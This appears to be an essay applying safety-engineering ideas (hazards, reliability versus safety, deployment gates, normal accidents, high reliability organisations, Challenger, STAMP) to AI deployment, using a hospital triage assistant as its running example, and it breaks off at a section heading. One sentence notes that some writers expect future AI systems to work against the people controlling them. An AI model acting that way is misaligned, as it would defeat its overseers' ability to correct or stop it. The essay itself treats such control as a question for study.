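# Safety engineering and accident prevention as a basis for fail-safe AI governance

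## Hazards, accidents and deployment gates

Safety engineering is the theory and practice of preventing accidents in machines and in the organisations that run them. Much of it dates from the decades after the Second World War. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces it to largely separate work in nuclear power and civil aviation, which both had to win over a sceptical public; in chemical manufacturing, where plants were growing and their contents becoming deadlier; and in the American missile programmes.

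Ballistic missiles changed how engineers approached safety. Aircraft engineers had long used a method called fly-fix-fly, in which they flew a design, investigated any crash, fixed the cause and wrote the fix into a standard. This method is good at preventing repeat accidents, but it was poorly suited to the Atlas F, an intercontinental missile kept in an underground silo. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 entering service, four had blown up in their silos during operational tests. In one silo, the designers had chosen the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, and had not considered that in peacetime it would have to be lowered again with the fuel still aboard. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism failed with five feet to go. The necessary modifications would have cost so much that the military retired the whole weapon. Because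 nuclear warheads were involved, the Department of Defense concluded that it could not wait for a first accident to learn from.

Proposals to hold back an AI system until there is good evidence that it is safe rest on the same idea. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort incoming patients by urgency. The assistant reads a nurse's intake notes and assigns each patient to a queue, and its supplier releases a new version every month. Safety engineers have a vocabulary for discussing whether the hospital should accept each version.

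### Losses and hazards

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of analysing hazards, starts by defining a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle, a polluted river or a failed mission. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. A hazard is an earlier state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough.

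At a nuclear power plant, for example, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, whatever the weather. Whether the release kills anybody depends partly on the wind direction and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is.

Beginners often mistake causes for hazards. A hydraulic leak, a distracted operator and a failed brake are causes. A hazard is a state that such causes can bring about, such as two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation. The distinction matters because a list of things that might break leaves out the accidents in which nothing breaks. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want the system to enter. An aircraft in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard, because the aircraft is meant to fly.

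In the hospital, the loss is a patient who dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late. The hazard is a patient with an urgent condition waiting in the queue for routine cases. A misspelt drug name, a badly trained model or a frozen screen could each put the patient in that queue. On a quiet night a nurse may notice before any harm is done, but on a crowded night nobody might check on the patient for three hours.

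### Risk and uncertainty

In everyday speech, "risk" covers any sort of danger. Decision theorists use the term only when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. When the probabilities are unknown, or nobody can list the outcomes, they call it uncertainty. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, illustrates risk with a roulette table and uncertainty with a choice between two dinner parties. Hansson argues that nearly every decision outside casinos and textbooks is made under uncertainty, and that engineers who treat such a decision as a matter of known probabilities have chosen to simplify it.

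Reducing uncertainty to a probability can go badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, which had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Designers also can't assign a meaningful probability to how people will respond to a machine they have not yet encountered. Hansson notes, for example, that drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later.

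Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, build both ideas into a definition. Safety, for them, means reducing the expected cost of harmful outcomes and also reducing the uncertainty about those outcomes that comes from missing knowledge. Ordinary training deals only with expected cost. It searches for the model $h$ with the lowest average error over $m$ past examples,

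$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's answer $h(x_i)$ lies from the right answer $y_i$. An average of this kind reveals little about cases that were rare or absent among the examples. There the model's answers come from its built-in assumptions, with no data to correct them. For the hospital's assistant such a case might be a heart attack without chest pain, or a disease that reached the city last week.

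*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) leaves probability out of the definition of risk and instead measures risk by how well a system's controls can keep its behaviour within safe limits. This has some appeal for software and management decisions, which do not fail at random and so have no failure rate to estimate. The probabilistic definition is still the usual one, though, and has the advantage of keeping risk and uncertainty separate.

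### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering, that reliable systems are therefore safe, is false.

A batch chemical reactor in England was reliable but unsafe. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve lifted and released the contents into the atmosphere.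 Every component had worked as specified, so more dependable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson points out that a rule requiring the water valve to open before the catalyst valve would have removed the problem.

A railway semaphore can be unreliable but still safe. Leveson's *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives semaphores as an example of fail-safe design because the signal goes to "stop" if its cable breaks. A semaphore whose cable snapped every week would delay trains, but it would not direct one into another. Each break would leave it in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the system can remain without causing a loss.

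Sometimes an engineer has to trade the likelihood of an accident against its severity. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

The gap between reliability and safety is even wider for a trained model, because failure can only be defined relative to a requirement. Nobody writes down the correct ranking for every possible patient, so much of what the hospital's assistant does isn't covered by a detailed specification. An assistant that always answers within two seconds has an excellent reliability record but may still be ranking the wrong patients last.

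### The order of preference in safe design

Engineers who target hazards rather than failures deal with them in an agreed order. According to Leveson's lecture notes, they first try to eliminate the hazard. If that is impossible, they try to make it less likely, then to control it if it occurs, and finally to limit the damage. The American military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, also lists its measures from most to least effective, according to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*. The standard aims to eliminate hazards wherever possible, and otherwise to reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

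In fire safety, for example, a builder can eliminate the hazard by using fireproof materials. Keeping flammable materials cool makes a fire less likely, firefighting equipment controls one that has started, and escape routes limit the damage. Fireproof materials come first because the other measures depend on a device working or a person acting correctly at the right moment.

The order is also a reason to start early. In the 2003 paper, Leveson cites an estimate that designers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions during the concept and requirements stages. Protective equipment added later usually costs more and works less well.

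The hospital could eliminate one route to its hazard by letting the assistant move patients up the queue but never down. It could make errors less likely by requiring better training data, control them by having a nurse recheck anyone who has waited half an hour, and limit the damage by keeping a resuscitation team near the waiting room. Eliminating a hazard often means giving up some of the system's usefulness. The hospital might well reject the upward-only rule because the urgent queue would soon grow too long for patients in it to be seen quickly.

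*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) gathers 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into four families. Varshney and Alemzadeh later looked for a machine learning counterpart to each.

| Family | Idea | Engineering example | Machine-learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Leave the hazard out | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can read, using only factors that cause the outcome |
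| Safety reserves | Build in more strength than the expected load needs | A bridge able to bear twice its greatest load | A model chosen to hold up when real cases differ from training cases |
| Safe fail | Stay safe when normal operation fails | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Add measures outside the core design | Audits, training, posted warnings | Careful interface design, open data |

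Some of these counterparts are weaker than the originals. A readable model can still be wrong, whereas an airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire. Large neural networks are not readable in Varshney and Alemzadeh's sense, which excludes explanations fitted to a complex model afterwards because they are not the rule the model actually uses. Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low is also unreliable, because its confidence means little where it had few training examples. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore advise sending every rare combination of features to a person, however high the model's confidence.

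### Deployment gates

A deployment gate is a decision point where a system or an update must meet stated conditions before it goes into use, or into wider use. It is a procedural safeguard. A gate keeps a hospital assistant of unknown safety away from patients, but it does not make the assistant safer. NASA (2013) uses such gates, called key decision points, for its space projects. At each one, a designated official, the Decision Authority, approves or refuses the move to the next phase.

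A full description of a gate includes the decision to be made, the evidence required, who decides, and what happens if the evidence is missing. The question has to be more specific than "Is the assistant safe?" so that somebody can answer it and later be held to the answer. An example is "May the March version sort adult patients in the emergency department, with a nurse checking the routine queue?"

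Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* rules, a supplier of health software must submit a plan for managing clinical risk, a log of hazards and a safety case report, which sets out a structured argument that the product is safe enough for its use. If these and the other assessments are satisfactory, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group issues a Clinical Authority to Release.

Evidence can look complete but be nearly worthless. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents, in which a second language model grades the answers. The team tested two graders on 1,200 cases each. The cheaper one returned perfectly formatted results every time, but it scored 0.603 at spotting answers that the documents did not support, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The stronger one scored 0.783.

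English rules divide safety decisions between manufacturers and the care organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that each group has its own standard, and that manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS guidance, a hospital may ask the supplier for its safety case report but must also make its own assessment. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) announced a study into why compliance in the NHS is low.

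It can be hard to identify who makes deployment decisions at an AI company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. If executives can overrule a safety group, its role is only advisory and they control the deployment gate.

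Gates differ most in how they handle missing evidence. Zeloni and colleagues allow four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Missing evidence can lead to review or to "not evaluable", but never to promotion, because averaging the available data would confuse "measured and bad" with "not measured". *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, has a similar scheme. It releases a version if its tests pass with enough coverage, blocks it if the test suite fails, and sends it to a person if the result is inconclusive or coverage is too low. The stated reason for not blocking inconclusive versions outright is that teams may be willing to accept them under human oversight.

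A conservative gate stays closed when the evidence is missing or unclear. A gate with manual review is conservative if the reviewer can only ask for more evidence, but not if the reviewer can approve the release without it.

Gates also differ by the stage of deployment at which they apply. At first release, the system has no record in real use, so the evidence has to come from analysis and tests. If the gate stays closed, the nurses continue sorting patients as they did before. A gate on wider use applies to a version that has already worked somewhere, say with adults on weekdays, and the question is whether children or Saturday nights are similar enough. At a gate on an update, the system has changed, so some of the evidence is about an earlier version.

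In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) stresses that an update can change an agent's behaviour without retraining the model, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's instructions, memory, tools and workflows. Lonkar would have developers freeze the new version, test it on fresh cases against margins they set beforehand, and then give it a limited release. Restoring the old version afterwards does not undo the new one's effects. For example, it would not bring back a patient whom staff had sent home because of the assistant's ranking.

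Companies that host the models used as graders alter them without notice, so Zeloni and colleagues discard a grader's validation whenever its model version changes. This caution fits older experience. Leveson observes in the 2026 paper that accidents usually follow some change in the system or its surroundings, and the lecture notes call for a new safety analysis for every such change.

The hospital's evidence about how its assistant treats patients comes from specific versions, and the next version may treat the same patients differently. A new version arrives every month, so the hospital has to decide whether to deploy each one before seeing it handle many of the rare, severe cases in which a wrong ranking could kill a patient.

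## Theories of how accidents happen

To judge a version before it harms anyone, the hospital needs some idea of how the harm would happen. It will look for parts that might break if it expects accidents to begin with a broken part, and spend its money on training if it expects them to begin with a careless nurse. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls such an idea an accident model and argues that every investigation, protective design and estimate of risk is based on one, even if the engineers don't realize it. The main models differ on what a deployment gate should examine and whether some systems should ever pass one.

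### Chains of events and layered defences

Early factory safety focused on open blades and unguarded belts. Injuries fell quickly at first, then more slowly once factories had dealt with the obvious dangers, and attention moved to the workers. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a book on industrial accidents in 1931 and became known for picturing an accident as a row of five dominoes. The dominoes stood for the worker's ancestry and social surroundings, a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each knocks over the next, so an employer can prevent the injury by removing one. Heinrich advised removing the unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and blamed 88 percent of accidents on unsafe acts.

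In the 1990s the British psychologist James Reason shifted attention from the chain of events behind an accident to the defences that should interrupt it. In his Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes. Some holes come from mistakes by the people operating the system. Others are latent conditions, Reason's term for weaknesses that designers and managers may have left behind years earlier. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

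The model fits the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. The first officer, who should have checked them, had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them. Water flooded the car deck, which had no dividers, and ran to one side as the ship turned. The ship tipped over, and 193 people died. A sister ship had once made the crossing from Dover with its bow doors open and arrived safely.

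A gate based on this model would require a list of the barriers between each hazard and the loss, with evidence that each works. The hospital would want to know who rechecks the routine queue, how often, and what happens when that person is busy.

One difficulty is that investigators have to choose where a chain of events begins. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables, but the pilot had practised flying on the engines alone and landed safely. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. The handler was part of the chain of events, but starting the chain there meant that nobody had to redesign the aircraft. In March 1974 another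 DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

Counting a plant's barriers can also overstate its safety. In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the gas that escaped killed at least 2,000 people. The plant had many defences on paper, but managers had switched off the refrigeration unit to save money and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to match the warmer tank. The gas reached the scrubber, which was meant to neutralise it, at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could handle. The flare tower for burning off escaped gas was out of action. The water curtain reached 50 feet at most, too low for the gas, which came out at 108 feet.

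Leveson argues that years of cost-cutting had left the plant in a state where almost any slip would have caused a disaster. This is compatible with Reason's model, in which one latent condition can open holes in several slices. But picturing the slices as separate encourages people to treat the holes as unrelated, and an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of barriers that can fail from the same cause will badly underestimate the danger.

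### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however many defences their owners add. He called these normal accidents because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. They occur in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot directly see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part immediately affects another, with "no slack or buffer or give" between the two (Perrow, quoted in Maas, 2018, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*). Complexity prevents the operators from understanding a fault, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out.

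Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The accident began when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance staff had left the pumps' valves closed. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open.

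The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to shut it. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. Meanwhile, steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water into the tank whose level they were watching, so the gauge read high. They had been trained to avoid overfilling that tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and roughly half the core melted. Little radiation escaped.

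The initial faults were all ordinary. Together they produced readings that indicated too much water when there was too little, and the core kept heating up while the operators tried to make sense of the readings. The relief valve was itself a safety device, which illustrates Perrow's argument that beyond some point, adding safety devices may increase the danger. Each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

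Perrow therefore wanted society to sort technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how costly it would be to do without them. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted genetic engineering, and kept chemical plants and aviation while improving them. A gate based on this approach would apply first to the type of system. If that type is complex and tightly coupled, and its worst accident is intolerable, no product of that type should pass, whatever its test results.

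Perrow's classification of industries has not matched their accident records very well. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that he rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners crashed very rarely. Manufacturing and mining got lower ratings, although refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents. One reason is that the ratings leave out the hazard. A bakery and a chemical plant both transform materials, but only the chemical plant contains anything that could poison a city.

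Perrow also rated whole industries, even though designs within an industry differ. Engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, for example. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before two collide. Perrow admitted that some of the ratings might have come from a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues still regard complexity and coupling as real sources of danger, but ones that a designer can often reduce, usually by giving up some efficiency.

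Other accidents may be unavoidable because they involve no error that anyone could have foreseen, even in principle. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls these epistemic accidents and argues that they happen, using the case of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its fuselage in flight in 1988. If they exist, simplifying a design won't remove them all, and a gate run by competent and honest people will sometimes let a dangerous system through.

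### High reliability organisations

Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They found expert staff, stable technical processes and constant attention to small problems. Karl Weick and colleagues later described five habits of such organisations: they worry about failure even when things are going well, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and pass decisions to the people with the most experience of the problem.

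They also rely on people checking one another. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Researchers in this school are wary of rigid rules, because the people doing the work may need to break a foolish one in an emergency.

The Bhopal plant can be seen as the opposite of such an organisation. Leaks were routine, and staff seldom investigated them. A company audit two years before the disaster had listed leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and filters being cleaned without safety disks inserted, and nobody made sure the plant corrected these problems. The chemical engineer running the unit resigned over falling safety standards, and an electrical engineer took over. Managers halved the maintenance and operating staff. The siren went off 20 to 30 times a week, so people could not tell a real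 alert from a routine one.

If the theory is right, a gate review should cover both the system and the organisation that will use it. A patient-sorting assistant might be acceptable in a hospital that investigates every near miss but not in one that punishes nurses for reporting them.

The main weakness is that the researchers picked organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, which cannot show that the shared habits produced the records. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations were unusual in ways that made safety easier. Their staff understood the technology almost completely. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. The researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little loss. A hospital whose AI assistant changes every month lacks both that stability and that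 understanding.

Front-line staff also don't always know enough to decide well. La Porte observed that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. But the sailor only has authority to make the situation safer, and there is usually little other traffic nearby. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

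The carrier's rule would suit a deployment gate. Anyone who sees a problem could close the gate, but only someone with a view of the whole system could open it. The rule works only if closing the gate is safe, which in the hospital depends on having enough nurses who can still sort patients without the assistant.

### The normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also become less safe without noticing, even if it keeps its experts and its reviews. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for how people come to accept a departure from the original standard because nothing bad has followed from it yet. Her case study was the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986.

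Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and two rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Neither memo seems to have received a reply.

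On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the main rings. Nobody reported this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, because the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. The shuttle kept flying, and each time the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

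They justified this with tests in which Thiokol cut pieces out of some rings. A ring still sealed with a cut 0.125 inches deep, more than twice as deep as the worst burn in a joint of that kind. In 1985, after a backup ring in another joint eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then waived it for six flights in a row.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had blown past the main rings in both boosters and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol's engineers in Utah raised the alarm and joined a telephone conference with NASA managers that evening. Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.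 The others asked him to quantify his concern, but he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. Under it, he said, NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, asked for five minutes off the line to talk it over.

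The discussion took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching, Boisjoly with photographs and Thompson with a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said it had to be a management decision. By Boisjoly's account, Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching.

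Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." They could not do so. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held that day. Nobody told the two senior officials above Marshall in the launch chain about the argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

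NASA held its readiness reviews on schedule throughout, but the reviews for the Challenger flight produced several inches of paper with no mention of the O-ring problem. Vaughan's theory explains how this could happen without anyone deciding to risk the crew's lives. Each time an O-ring burned but still sealed, engineers came to expect that much damage, and only a worse burn would concern them.

The theory is much easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because engineers often have good reasons to revise a limit as they learn more. The tests on cut rings must have looked like such a reason. The theory also explains the years of erosion better than the final evening, when the engineers objected strongly to something they did not regard as normal and managers overruled them.

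Even so, it suggests practical rules for a gate. The hospital could write down its limit on missed emergencies before seeing the results for a new version. Anyone who wanted to waive the limit would need approval from someone more senior, and a second waiver would need stronger reasons than the first. The hospital should also compare its current limits with those set when the assistant was introduced, because small relaxations can each look reasonable but add up to a large one. It should still require evidence that the system is ready, even if that means missing a deadline.

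### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's own theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. For each hazard, the system must obey a constraint, such as "aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart". A physical device, program, operator, manager or regulator has to enforce it. Each human or automated controller works from a model of the thing it controls and relies on feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality.

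This covers accidents in which no component failed, as at the English chemical reactor. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, in 1999 was probably another case. Its landing legs unfolded during the descent, which produced brief false signals in the touchdown sensors. This noise was normal and expected, but the software treated it as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The system lacked a control to keep the engines running until the craft reached the ground.

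STAMP can also describe *Challenger*. The O-rings were supposed to control the gas, and the launch decision was supposed to control the risk to the crew. Burned O-rings and engineers' concerns showed problems with both controls, but this feedback did not reach the officials who could have stopped the launch. They were working from a model of the shuttle in which the joints were sound. An AI deployment gate is the same kind of control as a launch decision, so it can also fail when warnings do not reach the people who decide.

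To apply the theory to a gate, the hospital would have to state the constraint, for instance that no patient with an urgent condition may wait unseen in the routine queue. It would then have to say who or what enforces the constraint, and how that enforcer would find out that it was being broken. STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, provides a procedure for doing this.

STAMP is so broad that an investigator can find some inadequate control after any accident, which makes it hard to imagine evidence that would count against the theory. It also gives no estimate of how likely an accident is, which a hospital would want if it could afford to fix only two of ten problems. The results also depend on where the analysts draw the boundary of the system, because they will not find a missing control in a part they left out.

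### Whether some systems should stay out of use

Perrow's theory implies that people should not build or deploy certain systems at all, while high reliability theory implies that a good enough organisation can run them. The historical record has not settled the argument. Scott Sagan collected a long list of near misses with American nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues remark that a reader can take it as proof of either good luck or effective defences.

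Perrow and the high reliability researchers disagreed about backups partly because they had different kinds of failure in mind. The high reliability researchers saw backups work in loosely coupled systems, where the danger was that one part or person might fail at random. Perrow was concerned with design errors, which a backup usually shares. *Challenger*'s second O-ring, a backup, failed along with the first, and managers had been more willing to launch in the cold because they trusted it.

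Leveson and colleagues conclude that accidents are neither normal nor abnormal for an industry as a whole, because risk depends on the particular design. This argument is persuasive where designers can loosen the coupling, but it does not refute Perrow's conclusion where they cannot do so without losing what makes the system useful, and where the worst accident is intolerable.

The two sides also disagree less about new technology than they appear to. The organisations that impressed La Porte and Roberts had stable processes and nearly complete technical knowledge. A system that nobody fully understands, and that changes every few weeks, meets neither condition. A supporter of high reliability theory therefore has reason to keep such a system away from the most dangerous uses, at least for now.

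### Applying the theories to AI

Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are especially prone to normal accidents. Often even the people who build them don't fully understand how they work, and systems connected to markets or networks can act faster than anyone can intervene. Automatic monitors and cut-offs add parts that may fail without anyone noticing, and people who trust these safeguards may take bigger risks. Competition, above all between armed forces, rewards speed and makes these problems worse.

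Maas allows for exceptions, such as an algorithm that advises on prison sentences. It may be biased, but courts act slowly enough for someone to catch a mistake. Coupling therefore depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The hospital's assistant is loosely coupled while a nurse reads its rankings, but would be tightly coupled if it ordered drugs by itself. Perhaps for this reason, Maas stops short of Perrow's remedy and tentatively recommends making systems less opaque, limiting their speed or autonomy outside their intended setting, and varying their designs so that one fault does not affect them all at once.

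*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas. One example is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla pointed out that the driver had not noticed the truck either. Federal investigators found that the system could not recognise a crossing truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Nothing in the car enforced the constraint that either the driver or the system must watch the road.

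Dobbe also discusses a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores. The system had no safeguard against false accusations and no way to detect the harm they did to families. These cases show that the theory can be used to explain AI accidents after they happen, but they are not evidence that it would have predicted them.

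*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of current practice. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart. Developers publish many such results, including scores for accuracy, bias, robustness and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want). Kroll and colleagues argue that these tests are necessary but measure a component. Safety is a property of the whole system of models, people and organisations, so no benchmark score can establish it.

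One of their examples is close to the hospital's problem. An American health care model selected patients for extra help, and its developers used the past cost of each patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less has been spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been worried about bias and still missed this. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have done the same harm despite excellent test results.

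They are also sceptical of relying on a person to catch the machine's errors. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who supervise automation without actively controlling it lose track of what is happening, which makes them poor backups. The nurse who rechecks the hospital's routine queue may therefore be a weaker barrier than she appears. A gate that accounted for this would require results from nurses and the assistant working together on a busy shift, as well as the assistant's score on stored cases.

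Much of the paper is about organisations. It lists habits that preceded past disasters, such as constant rush, hostility to bad news and safety reviews without the power to stop a release, and finds the same habits in AI companies. The list is plausible, but it comes from organisations that had disasters and does not count the rushed and secretive ones that avoided them, which is the reverse of the flaw in high reliability research.

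An obvious objection is that AI is too new for these theories to apply. Engineers specify how a valve should behave, whereas a model learns its behaviour from examples, and its builders discover much of what it can do only afterwards. Some writers on AI risk also expect that future systems, unlike valves or reactors, will work against the people controlling them.

Kroll and colleagues reply that the organisational causes of disaster do not depend on what the components are made of. Systems without AI can also behave strangely. On one shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a different kind of component, and the control modules began to read the same sensors differently.

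Their main counterexample is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. These services are complex and change constantly, yet they rarely go down. Engineers and management agree in advance on how much downtime is tolerable, an allowance called an error budget. When a service has used up its error budget, the engineers delay new features, which makes the budget an effective deployment gate for these services. Executives can overrule the engineers but have to accept a formal review afterwards.

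Site reliability engineering works under favourable conditions, because outages are frequent enough to count, everyone notices them, and the company that causes them loses money. But if an AI assistant ranks a patient wrongly, the patient may die without anyone connecting the death to the assistant. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that site reliability engineering accepts a certain amount of failure, while safety engineering tries to prevent defined losses altogether.

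They make a good case that AI companies can learn from older disasters. They are less useful on systems that might resist control, because they reject that framing as a distraction from harms already happening. They leave open whether STAMP needs to change for systems that learn from examples, and warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed STAMP analysis.

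## Fail-safe design and the need for a safe state

Any safeguard that works by stopping something is safe only if the stop leaves the system in a safe state. On an aircraft carrier, for example, any sailor can stop a landing. This rule is safe because the pilot can fly around and try again, but it would be dangerous for an aircraft that was almost out of fuel.

### What "fail-safe" means

A system is fail-safe if a failure puts it into a safe state. The term does not mean that the system cannot fail. Designers of fail-safe equipment assume that no part can be made failure-free.

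A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Leveson's lecture notes mention aircraft that are too unstable for a pilot to fly by hand. These aircraft cannot stop in mid-air if the flight computer fails, so they carry an analogue backup that does less but keeps them flying.

Fault tolerance is the ability to absorb a fault with little or no harm, for example by isolating the faulty part or switching to a spare. It is one way to make a system fail-operational. A hospital computer with two power supplies tolerates the loss of one, but its designers still have to decide what happens if both fail. Engineers do not always distinguish these terms. For instance, Leveson's notes list spare components under "fail-safe design in aviation".

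A design is fail-safe only against particular failures. The railway semaphore is safe against a broken cable, but not against a signaller who clears the line by mistake. Anyone who calls a system fail-safe should be able to name the failure and the state that follows it.

### Passive and active safeguards

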